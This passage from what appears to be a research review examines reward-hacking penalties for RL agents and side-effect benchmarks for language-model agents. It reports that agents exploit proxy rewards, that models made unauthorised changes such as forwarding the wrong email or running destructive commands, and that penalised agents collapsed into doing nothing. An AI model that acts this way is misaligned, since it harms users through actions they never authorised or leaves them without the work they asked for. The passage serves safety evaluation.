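These scores leave out visits to states that the reference policy never reaches. In traffic, longer classifier training halved ORPO's share of such visits, and the max-min agent made none. In the tomato gridworld, longer training cut ORPO's share from 0.025% to 0.003%, and the max-min agent's share was 0.001%. Such small shares matter only if the states are catastrophic. In traffic, ORPO's true reward rose by about 17 standard deviations and 0.038% of its visits were to these states, so they would have to be about 44,000 standard deviations worse than average to cancel the gain.

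In the pandemic task, the classifier-based count of unseen states was zero for every agent, but the worst-case score suggests that an agent did visit one. A score of −5.3 million implies an estimated chi-squared divergence of about 5 × 10¹³. Chi-squared is an average of μ/μ0 − 1 over the agent's time, so the agent must have visited at least one state that the classifier estimated to be tens of trillions of times as common under the agent as under the reference policy. For practical purposes, the reference policy never visits that state, but it was not counted as unseen because the classifier's output was still finite.

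Liu and colleagues also trained agents at nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every task except the chatbot. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of these 36 cases and the max-min method in 13. These correlations put ORPO at a disadvantage because they correspond to weights between 0.44σ̃ and σ̃, all more than twice the weight that had worked best in the original study. But the size of the weights doesn't explain ORPO's results in the tomato task, and it is unclear what does. Its true reward there never exceeded 0.84 at weights from 0.021 to 0.05, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 at 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.05 for the same algorithm.

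The most useful result for a designer may be that Liu and colleagues could choose the final correlation for the max-min method without the true reward. They used the worst-case return, and the agents they picked beat the reference policy in all five tasks.

### Reward hacking and side effects

All five tasks test for reward hacking, in which the proxy rewards bad behaviour such as blocking the ramp. None tests for side effects, which the proxy ignores. The chi-squared guarantee formally covers both, since the true reward can include a penalty for breaking the vase, but the experiments include no bystanders' property that the agent could damage on the way to its goal. Neither group ran its agents on SafeLife or the older side-effect gridworlds, which measure such damage directly.

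The pandemic task comes closest, because its proxy differs from the true reward only by leaving out political cost. Subtracting one from the other shows how much of this cost each agent caused in the retest:

| Agent | True reward | Political cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.01 | 0 |
| ORPO | −12.84 | 2.2 |
| ORPO, longer classifier training | −11.06 | 0 |
| Max-min | −11.01 | 0 |
| Max-min, true reward built from known features | −9.90 | 4.0 |

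The agent with the best true reward also had the highest political cost, but its gains on the other reward terms outweighed it. This is a success only if the designers accept that trade-off. If the omitted term stood for something that shouldn't be traded away, such as deaths caused by a lockdown, ranking the agents by true reward would put them in the wrong order. A test for side effects therefore has to report them separately from the total reward.

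The experiments also leave much of the design space untested. Every reference policy takes actions, so the experiments provide no evidence about baselines of inaction. They do not use squared distance or optimal transport to measure divergence. They do not test whether an agent interferes with people's actions to keep the world as the baseline would have left it.

### A rare harm that costs little

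The robot's house shows how a penalty can work as designed and still permit serious harm. The existing controller takes the shortcut in 1% of runs. Suppose that a new agent behaves identically, except that it takes the shortcut in 2% of runs and the safe route in 48% instead of 49%. Its share of time in Broken rises from 0.009 to 0.018, and it spends 0.0081 less at Goal and 0.0009 less in the Corridor. The chi-squared divergence is

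$$\chi^2=\frac{0.009^2}{0.009}+\frac{0.0081^2}{0.3969}+\frac{0.0009^2}{0.0441}\approx 0.0092$$

The square root is 0.096, so with λ = 0.18 the penalty is about 0.017. If the true reward beside a broken vase is −10 per step, the true return falls by 0.009 × 10 + 0.0081, or about 0.098, which is nearly six times the penalty.

In this house, the extra breakages earn the robot only 0.0009 in task reward, so it has no reason to cause them in this way. But if an error in the reward gave it more than 0.017 for them, it would do better by breaking the vase twice as often as the controller does than by copying the controller. Designers who knew about the −10 could use the formula for λ, which would give 0.46 and raise the penalty to 0.044, still less than half the harm. KL is weaker here because the divergence is only 0.0036, which gives a penalty of 0.003 even at the highest weight that lets *careful*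 beat the controller.

In general, if the baseline spends a small share p of its time in a bad state, doubling that share adds about p to chi-squared and incurs a penalty of about λ√p. The added harm is ph, where h is the severity, and it exceeds the penalty when h is greater than λ/√p, which is about 1.9 for the vase. Among accidents with the same expected harm ph, doubling the frequency of the rarest and most severe ones incurs the smallest penalty.

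The average true return can also hide the problem. If a broken vase is worth −10, the best policy at λ = 0.18 has a true return of 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the controller. The policy would pass a test based on average return, although it breaks the vase two and a half times as often as the controller.

### Judging an agent

To find out whether the agent breaks vases, a designer has to count the vases it breaks. One approach is to write a list of possible side effects before training, keep it out of the reward and the penalty, and use it only for scoring. Even an incomplete list is informative, because if the agent avoids the listed damage without having been trained on the list, that is some evidence that it also avoids damage missing from the list. This works only if the designer also keeps the list out of the choice of λ, for example by choosing λ on one set of environments and reporting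 results on another.

A trained agent should be compared with what would have happened without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that researchers often measure an agent against the best possible policy, which can't distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. The pandemic agent with a true reward of −10.24 scores far below the agent trained on the true reward (−2.65) but above the reference policy. Deploying it is therefore beneficial on this measure if people would otherwise use the reference policy. If they would realistically do something else, the designer needs a separate score for that alternative.

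*Unfamiliar states.* An agent can have a low average divergence and still visit states that are rare under the baseline, as the pandemic scores illustrate. To find these visits, designers can train a fresh classifier after the agent has finished learning and sort the agent's visits by their estimated ratio μ/μ0. If people can watch only a few recordings, the visits with the highest ratios are the best ones to review. In discrete environments, counting visits to each state is more reliable, but it depends on having enough baseline runs. A state that never appears in 1,000 baseline runs could still have up to about a 0.3% chance of occurring in any given run.

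If an agent completes n independent runs without an accident, we can conclude only that its accident rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. Reliably detecting that the rate has doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each policy. That many runs is practical in a simulator but not in a real house, where accidents would cause damage.

The designer should also report the share of runs with any accident, along with the average time spent in bad states. The report should include results for both the worst and the median training run.

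Another way to test an agent without the true reward is to score it on many plausible rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights that fitted a given correlation with the proxy, then compared the average and spread of each agent's scores. Max-min agents had the highest average and the lowest spread over a wide range of correlations. Liu and colleagues also computed the worst set of weights for each agent. For ORPO's pandemic agent, this set put heavy weight on political cost, which the proxy leaves out. This is a useful warning, but the method could reveal the problem only because political cost was on the list of features.

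### Language-model agents

Side effects have become much more practical to test in language-model agents, because software records every change the agents make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's actions, checks whether they achieved the goal, and separately flags any change outside the list. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but two emails match that description. Forwarding either one without asking counts as a violation.

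Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, so a test of task success alone would have passed them. Ambiguous requests led to many of these changes, even though the models were instructed to ask when in doubt. Without those requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Models with almost equal success rates differed greatly in how often they made such changes. DeepSeek V3.2 made them in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, although both reached the goal in about 88%.

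The benchmark measures whether a change was permitted, not how much harm it did, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. People outside the organisation could see about half of the violations. Three human reviewers who had no part in writing the benchmark agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes for which they had a clear majority view.

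Developers who use occupancy penalties usually take an existing model as the reference policy. If that model guesses when a request is ambiguous, an agent that guesses equally often incurs no penalty for guessing.

In a smaller study on 115 of the tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that always asked would never make an unauthorised change, so the benchmark also counts unnecessary questions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, divides task successes into harmful and safe ones and uses a single measure, the share of all tasks that end in safe success. An agent scores zero if it does nothing or if it always completes the task harmfully.

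Penalties can reduce harm without making an agent passive. *RLVP* trained a small open model on command-line tasks and penalized it each time it ran a destructive command, such as deleting a directory. Compared with training on task success alone, violations fell from 3.7 per episode to 0.7, while productive commands rose from about 4 to 13. Task success was 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Because both rates are so low, the experiment provides little evidence of how the penalty would affect task success in a model that could usually do the tasks.

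Other experiments in the same work ended in inaction. In one, a larger model trained to write machine-checked proofs received a penalty for every faulty step and no reward for finishing. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs, because it could avoid penalties by attempting nothing. Adding a reward for progress fixed this in only one run in three. In simulated airline customer service, penalties based on generic rules such as "confirm before acting" led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training. Penalties based on the airline's own procedures avoided this, but the resulting agent was no better on average than one trained without rules.

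*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why a KL penalty towards the original model may not prevent such a collapse, even though the original model does act. It considers a model that gains a point for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one and gets zero for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer whenever the model is confident enough. But if the model starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers its overall tendency to answer and can continue until it answers almost nothing.

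Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and v is a learned number, and that the original model has the value v₀. The KL penalty pulls v back towards v₀ with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma'(v)\,(v_0-v)$$

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. With v₀ = 3, the original model answers 95% of the time. When v has fallen to 0, the model answers half the time and the pull is 0.75. When v has fallen to −5, it answers 0.7% of the time and the pull is only 0.05, although the model is much farther from where it started. The curve is nearly flat there, so the penalty hardly affects training, and neither does the reward. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't change how the drift slows down. The model can eventually recover, but only after an extremely long time.

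For a single response, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so an occupancy penalty would have the same weakness. However, a designer can easily detect the collapse by logging the KL divergence from the original model and the share of questions answered. At v = −5 the divergence is about 3 nats, so the collapse will be visible in the logs long before training corrects it.

None of these language-model studies trained an agent with an occupancy penalty over many turns. The office benchmark would suit a direct test because it records the state of every email, event and ticket, so the penalty could compare those states instead of the wording of the agent's commands.
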